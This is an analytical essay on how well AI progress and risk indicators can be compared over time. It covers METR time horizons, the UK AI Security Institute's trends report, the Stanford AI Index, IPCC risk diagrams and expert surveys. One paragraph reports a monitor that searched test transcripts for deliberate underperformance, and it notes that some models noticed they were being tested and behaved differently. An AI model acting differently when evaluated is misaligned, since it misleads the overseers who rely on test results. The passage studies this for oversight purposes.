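METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models had solved it, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time.

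The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task in METR's suite is not much harder for AI than a 2-minute one. A model needs far less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian checked their curve by hiding some groups of tasks and predicting how the models would do on them. The curve's predictions were better than those from a version of METR's method on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, from around the time of GPT-4. For the strongest models, the two methods gave almost the same results.

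Both versions of GPT-4 fall inside the flat region, so the 57% drop in the January revision, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, reflects a much smaller change in ability than the percentage suggests. That drop still helped shorten the doubling time for the period since 2023, so some of the apparent speeding-up between TH1 and TH1.1 may come from a part of the scale where a difference in minutes reflects little difference in ability.

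Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in METR's figures. They estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart therefore works well as a measure of relative ability on these tasks. Its axis label is weaker, because readers may use it to translate ability into the length of a job.

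The relationship could bend again at untested lengths. If one-day and one-week tasks were about equally hard for AI, a model could go from a one-day horizon to a one-week horizon with only a small improvement. Plotting difficulty against human time whenever a suite gains longer tasks, as Nguyen and Fithian recommend, would show such a bend.

### A steadier slope than level

The human times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous analysis from late November, ErnestScribbler (2026) points out that METR treats each task's human time as exact. But some times come from one or two people, some are estimates, and the average leaves out everyone who failed the task.

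ErnestScribbler carried these uncertainties through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

The slope is steadier because an error that scales every task's human time by the same factor doesn't change it. Suppose three successive models have horizons of one, two and four hours, but all the human times should be 2.3 times as long. The corrected horizons are 2.3, 4.6 and 9.2 hours, which still double from one model to the next.

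But the error matters a great deal for a threshold. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, or five months at TH1.1's pace since 2023. If a government required extra safeguards once models reached a 16-hour horizon, the rule could take effect five months too early or too late.

The two main errors in the human times may partly offset each other. Counting failed attempts lengthens the estimated task times, which raises the horizons. But METR's analyst argued that the longest time estimates in a noisy set are likely to be too high, and that correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by around 30%. The right correction could be anything from nothing to 60%.

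ErnestScribbler's finding that the doubling time is robust covers errors in the human times but not the choice of tasks, which helped shorten the doubling time by a fifth in January. Without more data from METR, ErnestScribbler also couldn't test for one error that could change the slope. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

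### The AI Security Institute's first trends report

The UK AI Security Institute's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 draws on two years of tests of more than 30 AI systems. The institute ran most tasks ten times per model, which reduces the effect of a single lucky or unlucky attempt on the results but can't compensate for an unrepresentative set of tasks.

UK AISI sorts its cybersecurity tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need to complete them: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, and by 2025 they completed half. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task, which usually requires more than ten years' experience.

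These levels suit a series well because they don't depend on which models are available. The institute can add harder tasks to a level, or a new level above expert, without changing what the existing levels mean. It still has to apply the definitions consistently. The report's summary links apprentice-level tasks to less than one year of experience, while its glossary defines an apprentice as someone with one to three years.

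The institute also measured time horizons for cybersecurity, using METR's method but with experts' estimates of how long each task would take a person. It found that the horizon doubled roughly every eight months. It regards this as an upper bound on the doubling time, so the true pace may be faster. On METR's old suite, the doubling time was about five and a half months for models released since 2023. The difference could mean that AI is improving more slowly at hacking than at programming, but the two organisations also used different tasks and obtained the human times in different ways.

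UK AISI discloses in an appendix that its charts place each model at its original release date, even where it tested a later checkpoint. This affects some models released before 2025, for which it used a version that the developer saved or updated after release. UK AISI accepts that it may therefore have underestimated the pace of improvement in some places. Suppose the original version of a 2023 model would have solved 10% of the tasks and the later checkpoint solved 20%. If a 2025 model solves 50%, the chart shows a gain of 30 percentage points when the real gain was 40.

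Many of the charts also follow the best result so far, which can push a trend in the opposite direction. Such a line can never fall, and lucky results raise it. If five models all have a true success rate of 40% and each measurement has a standard error of 5 points, the highest of the five scores will average about 46%. An institute that tested more models each year would therefore record a little progress even if the models had not improved. The effect is small compared with a rise from 9% to 50%, but it could matter when comparing two consecutive editions.

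Outsiders can't correct for either problem, because the institute doesn't name the models and withholds details of its high-risk tasks. As with RAND's index of biological tools, staff could still repeat the old tasks in private and publish how much the results changed. UK AISI has said it aims to publish regular editions while refining its methods, so how useful the first edition is as a baseline depends on whether later ones keep some of its series unchanged.

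### One scaffold for everyone, or the best for each?

Scaffolds improve along with models, so evaluators have to decide whether to include that improvement in the trend. UK AISI plotted two lines for the SWE-bench programming test, one for the strongest model with a simple scaffold and one for the strongest combination of model and scaffold then available. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, a new model with a simple scaffold didn't match the previous generation's best agent.

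The two lines have since moved closer together, so the simple scaffold shows faster recent progress than the best scaffold on the same test. UK AISI can't tell whether scaffolds now matter less, scaffold developers haven't caught up with the latest models, or the benchmark is close to saturation. Someone who saw only one of the lines wouldn't know about this difference.

Scaffolds can also change how many tokens a model needs. The institute's staff spent two weeks improving a scaffold for cybersecurity tasks, which raised one leading model's success rate by nearly 10 percentage points. To reach a success rate of 25%, the model needed about 13% as many tokens as it did with an unoptimised scaffold. If two editions use the same token budget but different scaffolds, a difference in scores may therefore come from the scaffolds rather than the models.

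METR lets the scaffold vary by model and chooses each scaffold after trying it on a separate set of practice tasks. The options include general-purpose scaffolds and products such as Claude Code and Codex. This is a sensible way to estimate each model's best performance, but the resulting trend combines improvements in models and scaffolds, and a model paired with an unsuitable scaffold will look weaker than it is.

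### ARC-AGI starts again with each version

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, has taken a very different approach from METR. Its designers look for problems that people can solve and current AI models can't, and each version of the test has its own scale. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, as Chollet and colleagues reported in the paper that introduced it. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the best models scored under 1%, although people could solve all of its environments. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on the second version and 70.3% on the third.

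Each version clearly measures something limited, which is how close AI has come to doing what people already can. But scores from different versions don't form a series. Scores on a new version start low because of the problems its designers chose, so a low start isn't evidence that progress has stalled. Nor can anyone tell whether going from 3% to 95.8% on one version was a bigger advance than going from under 1% to 70.3% on the next. Astra was tested on both, but its score on the older version is too close to the maximum to be a good basis for comparing scores across the two.

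Even within ARC-AGI-3, the result depends on the set-up. Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up. With one adapted for OpenAI's models, it scored 100%, which the foundation verified. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up, according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, so Astra is either about 9 points behind Fable or 21 points ahead, depending on which Astra score is used. The standard set-up is the right one for comparing models or years, while the adapted one better shows what Astra can do with help.

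A model may also recognise that it is being tested. UK AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming. It found no model openly reasoning about underperforming, but in a few cases models noticed the test and acted differently. If newer models notice more often, a safety score could improve from one edition to the next without any change in how the models behave in ordinary use. To check for this, evaluators can report how often models mentioned being tested in each edition and whether their results differed when they did.

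## Has the Stanford AI Index produced comparable yearly trends?

The Stanford AI Index mostly collects results from elsewhere, whereas METR and the UK AI Security Institute run their own tests. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) now produces the Index, which has tracked the field since 2017. The ninth edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), has nine chapters on subjects from technical performance to public opinion.

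The AI Index team collects some of the data itself, by asking conference organisers for attendance figures and using keywords and software to find AI papers and patents. Much of the rest comes from partners. The data company Quid supplies investment figures, the consultancy McKinsey supplies a survey of companies, and Lightcast supplies an analysis of job advertisements. The team takes benchmark scores from leaderboards and company announcements, and assumes that the companies' own figures are accurate. A trend in the Index can therefore break because a supplier changes its method, even if Stanford changes nothing.

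### Three editions of one chapter

The technical performance chapter of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* lists 28 benchmarks and leaderboards in its table of contents. The same chapter of the *AI Index Report 2026* lists 33, including only half of the 28 from 2025.

| Change from 2025 to 2026 | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Kept under the same name | 14 | MMLU (general knowledge), GPQA (graduate-level science), SWE-bench (programming) |
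| Replaced by a new version | 1 | ARC-AGI, now ARC-AGI-2 |
| Dropped | 13 | HumanEval, GSM8K, MATH, BigCodeBench, RE-Bench |
| Added | 18 | OSWorld (using a computer), Cybench (hacking), six tests of finance and law |

The 2024 edition handled such changes better, listing some of the benchmarks dropped since 2023 and giving saturation as the reason. The technical chapter overviews in the next two editions discuss saturation in general but don't list the dropped benchmarks. Only a few series, including MMLU, GPQA, SWE-bench and the Arena ratings, appear in the technical chapters of all three editions.

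The 2026 chapter probably dropped HumanEval and GSM8K because the 2025 chapter had already described both as saturated. The removal of BigCodeBench is harder to explain, since the best AI system had solved only 35.5% of its tasks, compared with a human standard of 97%. Losing RE-Bench matters more for tracking risk, because it compares AI agents with human experts at AI research. In the 2025 edition, agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. The 2026 chapter has no new RE-Bench figure for comparison.

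Cybench first appeared in the chapter in 2026 with a top score of 93%, up from 15% in 2024, so scores have little room to rise in the next edition.

A series can also keep its name while what it measures changes. In 2025 the team reported that AI systems solved 2% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. In 2026 it reported 31.3%, but only for Tier 4, the hardest group, so comparing the two figures would understate the progress. The top score on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests how well models use software tools, rose from about 74% to 77.5%. However, earlier versions focused more on single requests, while tasks for AI agents now make up 40% of the overall score, so the rise is weak evidence of how much models improved.

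Borrowed leaderboards can also leave out the best models. According to the 2026 chapter, the best model had scored 66% on Video-MMMU, a test of learning from educational videos, compared with 74.4% for humans. The leaderboard behind this claim included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but no GPT-5 or Gemini 3 model. Google had reported 87.6% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

### Measuring models against people

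The chapter's headline chart puts different benchmarks on one axis by comparing each year's best model with people:

value = 100% × best model's score ÷ human baseline

On GPQA, for example, the best 2025 score was 93% and the expert baseline is 81.2%, which gives a value of about 115%. The chart is one of the steadier parts of the Index. In 2026, the team kept all eight benchmarks from 2025 and added OSWorld, SWE-bench Verified and the mathematics competition AIME.

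Dividing by a human score doesn't put the benchmarks on a common scale the way statistical linking tries to. No model can score more than 100%, so the highest possible result relative to the human baseline differs between benchmarks. It is 123% for GPQA but only 111% for MMLU, which has a baseline of 89.8%. A flat line at 110% would mean that models had almost reached the maximum score on MMLU, whereas on GPQA it could mean that progress had stalled.

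The human baseline can also change between editions. For MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, the 2025 chapter gives a human score of 82.6%, which is the middle of the published results for weaker, middling and stronger experts. The 2026 chapter gives 88.6% and labels it the best human expert. The best model of 2025 scored 87.6%, which is 106% of the old baseline but 99% of the new one, so whether AI overtook human experts on this test that year depends on the edition used.

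### SWE-bench Verified: 60% of what?

In SWE-bench Verified, a model is given a real software project and a description of a fault, and must write a repair that passes the project's tests. The 2026 chapter reports that performance rose from about 60% in 2024 to "close to 100%" in 2025. However, the top score on the leaderboard in the same chapter is 76.8%, and a timeline of model releases gives just over 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

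The two sets of figures measure different things. The main findings at the front of the full report state the 60% and the near-100% as shares of the human baseline. The sentence in the chapter omits this, although the surrounding passage is about human baselines.

The chapter gives human baselines for GPQA, MMMU and OSWorld, but not for this benchmark. If people scored about 80%, for instance, a score of 77% would be close to 100% of the baseline, and 60% of the baseline in 2024 would be a raw score of 48%. That is close to the 49% that Anthropic reported for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, but far below the 71.7% that the previous edition of the AI Index gave for 2024. The higher figure came from o3, which OpenAI had announced but not yet released. The AI Index team may have decided to leave o3 out.

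Comparing the raw scores in the two editions gives a rise of five percentage points, from 71.7% to 76.8%, while the headline gives a rise of 40. Neither comparison is clean, because the 2026 leaderboard tested every model with the same simple scaffold, whereas OpenAI had reported its own result for o3.

Some press coverage left out that the scores were percentages of a human baseline. Claw Times, a news site, reported that scores "jumped from roughly 60% in 2024 to near 100% in 2025", which would mean that AI could solve almost every task. In another article, Claw Times kept the words "of the human baseline" but concluded that agents had effectively reached human level on standardised software engineering tasks. This goes further than the evidence, because readers of the chapter can't check who the humans were or how well they did.

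In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark. Models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflates scores, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. It therefore isn't obvious whether the trend was too steep or too flat. The AI Index came out two months later, and its section on the benchmark doesn't mention OpenAI's judgement.

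### What a lead of "2.7%" means

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, uses votes from its users to give models ratings like those of chess players. In March 2026, the best US model was rated 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464. The AI Index team divided the 39-point gap by 1,464 and reported a US lead of 2.7%. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), Stanford's summary, repeated the figure under the heading "The Lead Evaporates".

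A percentage of a rating has no meaning, because the zero on the scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, nothing about the models would change, but the lead would become 1.6%. If it subtracted 1,000, the lead would be 8.4%. Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning, and it gives the stronger model's expected win rate:

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A gap of 39 points corresponds to a win rate of about 56%. The table applies the formula to other gaps in the Index.

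| Comparison | Gap in points | Percentage in the Index | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best closed over best open-weight model, May 2023 | 174 | 15.2% | 73% |
| Best closed over best open-weight model, March 2026 | 49 | 3.3% or 3.4% | 57% |
| Best US over best Chinese model, March 2026 | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |
| Best US over best Chinese model, February 2025 (2025 edition) | 23 | 1.7% | 53% |
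| Best US over best Chinese model, February 2025 (2026 edition) | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |

The 49-point gap appears as two different percentages, apparently because the team divided it by the higher rating in one place and by the lower rating in another.

The last two rows describe the same month. In the 2025 edition, a Google model led with 1,385 points and the Chinese company DeepSeek had 1,362. In the 2026 edition, OpenAI's o1 led with 1,405 and DeepSeek's R1 had 1,400. According to a note in the 2026 edition, its ratings use "style control", an adjustment for features such as the length and formatting of answers, which probably explains much of the difference. The team downloaded the whole history under the new rule, so the series within the 2026 edition is consistent. On that series, the US lead grew from 5 points to 39 in about a year. Both gaps are small, but saying only that the gap has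 "effectively closed" leaves out that it widened.

Ratings also depend on who votes and which models compete. Chen and colleagues found that voters became harder to please between 2023 and 2024, and a rating is always relative to the other models on the site. The AI Index team cites research by Singh and colleagues, who argue that companies could test several versions of a model on Arena and keep the weaker results private. If a company tested ten equally good versions, and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would average about 15 points above the true one, more than a third of the US lead.

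Arena ratings would be a weak sign of danger even if they were perfectly stable, because most voters ask ordinary questions. A model that wins 56% of those votes could be much better or no better than its opponent at hacking or biology.

### The warning about invalid questions

The AI Index team is fairly open about the weaknesses in its data. In 2026 it warned about saturation, contamination, poorly documented benchmarks and company results that outsiders couldn't reproduce. It also cited a review that found invalid questions in nine popular benchmarks, at rates from 2% for MMLU's mathematics questions to 42% for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

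The 42% figure is probably a misreading. The chart's axis is labeled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious items that turn out to be faulty. According to the same page, the reviewers' method reached a precision of up to 84%, and 42 out of 50 is exactly 84%. Most likely, experts confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 GSM8K questions that the method ranked as most suspicious, and someone later read the count as a percentage. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 questions, so 42 faulty ones would be about 3% of it, not counting any that the method missed.

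A 3% error rate is a problem near the top of the scale, where the best models differ by a point or two. It wouldn't undermine a rise from 20% to 80%, but a 42% error rate would make almost any score on the test suspect.

### Money, adoption and jobs

The investment figures are more consistent. Quid searches company descriptions for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", then adds up the companies' deals. Lynch reports global corporate investment of $581.7 billion in 2025, up 130%. That implies about $253 billion for 2024, close to the $252.3 billion in the previous edition, so late corrections had little effect on the trend. The main weakness is that the data include companies based on how they describe themselves. If more companies adopt the AI label, measured investment rises even if their work hasn't changed. This could explain a small part of the increase, but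 is unlikely to explain a doubling in one year.

The adoption figures come from McKinsey, which surveyed 1,993 people in 105 countries in the summer of 2025. The share who said their organisations used AI rose to 88%, from 78% in the previous edition. The sample isn't random, and McKinsey weights the answers by each country's economic output, which gives some respondents much more influence than others. The rise therefore can't be judged by the margin of error for a random sample of that size, about 1.4 points, which would rule out chance alone as the cause. The 88% also includes both companies that rely on AI and companies that have tried it in a single department.

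Lightcast counts a job advertisement as an AI job if it mentions any of more than 300 skills. It added 24 skills for the 2026 edition and marked them in yellow in the appendix, so readers can see how the definition grew. Lightcast keeps job advertisements from 2010 onwards, so it can recount earlier years with the new list.

Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, with an 80% drop in the last year alone. If 100 people moved in 2017, about 55 moved in the second-to-last year and 11 in the last. The figures probably come from Zeki, a company that tracks specialists' careers through public information. Zeki warns that people often update their profiles late, and when a profile has a gap, the company assumes that the person hasn't moved. The latest year will tend to show too few moves as a result, just as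 the latest year in an incident database shows too few incidents. The fall may be real, but the next edition could revise it considerably.

### The series closest to risk

Three series in the AI Index bear more directly on harm: reported incidents, responsible AI tests and transparency scores. The incident counts for 2024 and 2025 both come from the AI Incident Database, but they are affected by reporting habits and late entries, so they can show whether recorded incidents rose or fell but not the rate of harm.

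The responsible-AI benchmarks have changed more. In 2024 the team tabulated which leading developers reported results on TruthfulQA, RealToxicityPrompts, ToxiGen, BOLD and BBQ. Of these five, only BBQ appears in the works cited for the 2026 chapter on responsible AI. The team also found that developers' reporting on such benchmarks "remains spotty", so even a fixed list of benchmarks would have many missing results.

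Replacing one safety benchmark with another meant to measure the same concept could change a model's ranking even if its behavior stayed the same. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure, such as bias or refusal, and checked whether those in the same group ranked the models similarly. For safety concepts, the agreement was often weak.

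Repeating the same test every year doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. BBQ asks questions designed to reveal social stereotypes. Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings on BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests. A rising BBQ accuracy score could therefore mainly reflect better reasoning. Yet this score is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model.

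The transparency scores come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a separate project that rates how much AI companies disclose. The average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100. But the later round added questions about data acquisition, usage data and monitoring, and rated Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Suppose ten companies still averaged 58 and three newcomers averaged 20. The overall average would fall by 9 points to 49, half the reported drop, even if no company disclosed less. The project could separate these effects from real changes in disclosure by publishing the average for companies in both rounds, on the questions that stayed the same.

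### A verdict for each kind of series

| Series | What readers can compare across editions | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Direction and approximate size of the change | Whether the search terms or the types of deal changed |
| Adoption | Direction | Who answered, and what counted as use |
| Capability | Direction and often ranking, on an unchanged benchmark | Version, scaffold, human baseline and scoring rule |
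| Harm and responsibility | At most direction, and often not even that | Which tests, companies and late entries the figures include |

The AI Index is thus most consistent on money and least consistent on harm, which limits its use for tracking risk. Stanford HAI doesn't present the Index as a risk assessment, however. HAI aims to give policymakers, researchers and the public evidence for their own decisions, and an informative new benchmark is more useful for that than a saturated old one. The team also publishes the data behind its charts, so an analyst can build a more consistent series than the one in the report.

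That defence justifies the choice of benchmarks better than it justifies unexplained changes. The introduction to the 2026 edition describes the Index as "focused on revealing the long-term patterns underneath the headlines", and readers can't see a long-term pattern if they don't know when the measure changed. The team could bring back its 2024 list of dropped benchmarks and extend it to include changes in human baselines, data suppliers and scoring rules. The 2026 list would have included the new baseline for MMMU and the new Arena ratings.

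## Can expert panels and surveys provide a steadier series than tests?

Experts can keep answering the same question long after a benchmark saturates. They can also weigh things that no test score covers, such as whether criminals want to use a model and whether its safeguards work. Climate scientists have repeated judgements of this kind since 2001, and their record shows how changes in the evidence and the experts affect the results.

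### Reading the burning embers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, groups the dangers of warming under five "reasons for concern":

- damage to threatened systems such as coral reefs
- extreme weather
- the uneven distribution of harm
- total damage worldwide
- large-scale singular events, such as the collapse of an ice sheet

The IPCC's "burning embers" diagram has one column for each of its "reasons for concern" about climate change. Height shows the rise in global temperature since pre-industrial times, and colour shows the level of risk the authors expect at that temperature. The colours run from white through yellow and red to purple, which the IPCC added in 2014 for very high risk. Blurred boundaries between colours show uncertainty.

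This layout separates how far the world has warmed from how dangerous a given amount of warming would be. If a column turns red at a lower temperature in a new report, the authors now judge that amount of warming to be more dangerous, regardless of how much the world has warmed since the last report.

The risk estimates have mostly risen. Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues (2020) report in *Burning Embers* that the boundary between moderate and high risk, averaged over the diagram's five columns, fell from 2.85°C in the 2001 report to 1.5°C in an update based on the 2007 report. For large-scale singular events, high risk began at about 5.5°C in 2001 but below 2°C in 2018. The 2022 report raised the estimated risks again in every category, according to C2ES (2022), an American climate policy group.

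### New evidence or new authors?

Only two of the 19 people who wrote the relevant chapter in 2007 had worked on the 2001 version, and the 2001 team hadn't systematically documented how it reached its judgements. The definitions also changed. From 2014, a risk counted as moderate only if scientists had at least medium confidence that they could detect the impacts and attribute them to climate change. This stricter rule probably helps explain why the risk from extreme weather began at slightly higher temperatures in 2014 than in 2007, one of the few cases in which the judged risk fell.

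To separate the causes, Zommers and colleagues redrew the old diagrams with one colour scale and one temperature scale, then looked for research findings that could account for the remaining shifts. Ice sheets are a convincing case, because the 2014 authors cited new evidence that they had shrunk in the last warm period between ice ages, when the world was no more than 2°C warmer than in pre-industrial times. Zommers and colleagues conclude that advances in science explain most of the changes, but accept that a full explanation would need more work. Some of them had helped to write the IPCC reports, so they weren't disinterested. A cleaner test would be to have the new team rate the old literature under the new definitions, because any difference from the old rating would then come from the people and the method.

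The reference period can also mislead readers. In 2001 the IPCC gave many of its risk estimates for warming relative to 1990, when the world had already warmed by about 0.6°C. A 2°C rise in those estimates is therefore about 2.6°C above pre-industrial levels. Someone who missed this would introduce an error of about 0.6°C, more than 40% of the 1.35°C fall in the average boundary.

Since 2014, IPCC authors have also attached a confidence level to each boundary, based on the type and amount of evidence and how well it agrees. Confidence can rise while the boundary stays put. The boundaries for threatened systems have hardly moved, for example, but later studies showed more clearly how warming and more acidic seawater together damage coral. Authors who narrow a boundary usually have to accept lower confidence in it, so a narrower boundary in a later report may not mean that scientists know more.

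The IPCC tried a more formal procedure for a 2019 report on land. Eight authors drew on a shared database of more than 300 articles and agreed on criteria for each risk level. Each author then estimated the boundary temperatures alone, with reasons, and could revise the estimates after seeing everyone's anonymous answers. In a third round, they discussed each boundary with a facilitator until they agreed. Between the first and second rounds, the spread of answers on food stability shrank for two of the three boundaries. The experts may have learned from each other's evidence, or they may have been herding, which means moving towards the group's view because others hold it. Publishing the first-round answers lets readers see how far the group moved, but not why it moved.

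### The International AI Safety Report

The closest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which has had two full editions, in January 2025 and February 2026. Both editions use the same three groups of risks, but the contents of the third group changed almost completely.

| Group | Sections in January 2025 | Sections in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyberattacks; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
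| Malfunctions | Reliability; bias; loss of control | Reliability; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Jobs; the global research divide; market concentration; environment; privacy; copyright | Jobs; human autonomy |

Seven of the 13 risks kept their own sections. Two of these became broader. For example, "influence and manipulation" can include a chatbot that tries to influence one person as well as a campaign aimed at voters. The report still covers general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task.

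The 2026 edition lists developments since the first one, which helps readers more than the US threat assessment does. However, the list mainly records new evidence and events, such as developers adding safeguards because they couldn't rule out that a model would help novices make weapons. Readers learn why concern might have grown, but not how much the panel's judgement changed. The panel doesn't rate each risk on a fixed scale, so readers have no equivalent of a colour boundary to compare.

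Two Key Updates were published between the editions, in October and November 2025, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The first was mostly about capabilities and the second about risk management and technical safeguards. Because they update different parts of the report, they don't form a series with each other.

The law firm Trowers & Hamlins notes that the 2026 edition also uses scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. Numerical forecasts would give the third edition specific figures to update, if its authors repeat the same questions.

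### The UN panel's first report

A second scientific panel, the UN's 40-member body, began reporting on 1 July 2026 with the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 and will inform a meeting of governments in New York that May, according to a press release from the United Nations (2026). According to Mila (2026), a Canadian AI institute, the panel's co-chairs described the preliminary report as a common baseline. By this they meant a body of evidence that all governments can use, not a fixed reference point for measuring change.

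The UN has so far announced a schedule. Whether the 2027 report is comparable with the 2026 one will depend on how much of the structure stays the same. The subject areas listed by UN News (2026) include the environment, human rights and child safety, so the UN panel could cover some of the risks that the Safety Report dropped. The two panels are not independent, though, because the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. If both became more worried in the same year, that would be weaker evidence of rising risk than if they had no members in common.

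### Asking a new crowd each time

Surveys produce numbers more readily than panels that write reports. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all its questions were identical to those in the two earlier rounds, which is better continuity than most AI benchmarks have had.

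*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey results. Some researchers estimated when unaided machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, while others estimated when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast for each question reached a 50% chance.

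| Round | Researchers who answered | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations therefore shouldn't be later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. AI Impacts assigned the wordings at random, so the gap doesn't come from asking different kinds of people. One possible reason for the gap is that the occupations version began with questions about particular jobs, which may have brought practical obstacles to mind.

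Neither date is safe to rely on, but the direction of change is a little more trustworthy. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, ChatGPT appeared and both dates moved earlier, one by 13 years and the other by 48. From 2016 to 2022, however, the dates from the two wordings moved in opposite directions, one a year earlier and the other 26 years later.

The 13-year shift also doesn't measure how far individual researchers changed their minds, because AI Impacts recruited a new sample. The 2023 round was nearly four times as large as the previous one and drew on six conferences and journals instead of two. Restricting the comparison to authors from the original two conferences would remove that difference, but not differences in who chooses to reply. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic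 about their field. A constant bias of this kind would largely cancel out of a trend, but a bias that grew as AI became more famous would distort it.

### Asking the same people again

A fixed panel avoids part of this problem, since the same people answer each time and their individual quirks cancel out. If *n* people answer in each round and their answers have a standard deviation of *s*, the standard error of the change in the average is

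s × √(2(1 − ρ)/n)

where ρ is the correlation between one person's answers in the two rounds. With a new sample each time, ρ is zero. Suppose 200 people answer and *s* is 1. The standard error is 0.10 with a new sample, but about 0.045 with a panel whose answers have a correlation of 0.8. A rise of 0.15 could easily be chance in the first case and would be fairly clear in the second.

Panels have weaknesses of their own. If the most worried members drop out, the panel's average level of concern falls even though nobody has changed their mind. Spending a year filling in forecasts may also change how members think. And a panel recruited in 2025 leaves out everyone who has entered the field since, so it gradually stops representing current experts. A new sample therefore gives a better picture of what the field thinks now, although a panel is better for finding out whether people have changed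 their minds.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit, runs the main panel of this kind, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy and colleagues, 2025) describes its monthly surveys of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people from industry and policy institutes. About 60 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and about 1,400 members of the public also answer. Not everyone replies each month, and LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covers 277 experts, about four-fifths of the panel.

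Each wave of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s monthly panel has its own subject. The ninth was about catastrophes and other harms, and the tenth, described in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, was about benefits. The panel therefore doesn't produce a monthly series of answers to the same questions. FRI first repeated a question in the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, nine months after first asking it.

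That question was how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares only people who answered both times, 264 of them experts or superforecasters. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25.

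Because the respondents were matched, this is good evidence that experts changed their minds, though only modestly. About 15% of participants moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one, so the averages hide a lot of movement in both directions. Averaging also treats the step from decade to century as equal to the step from century to millennium. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level doesn't depend on that assumption, and it rose from 38% to 53%.

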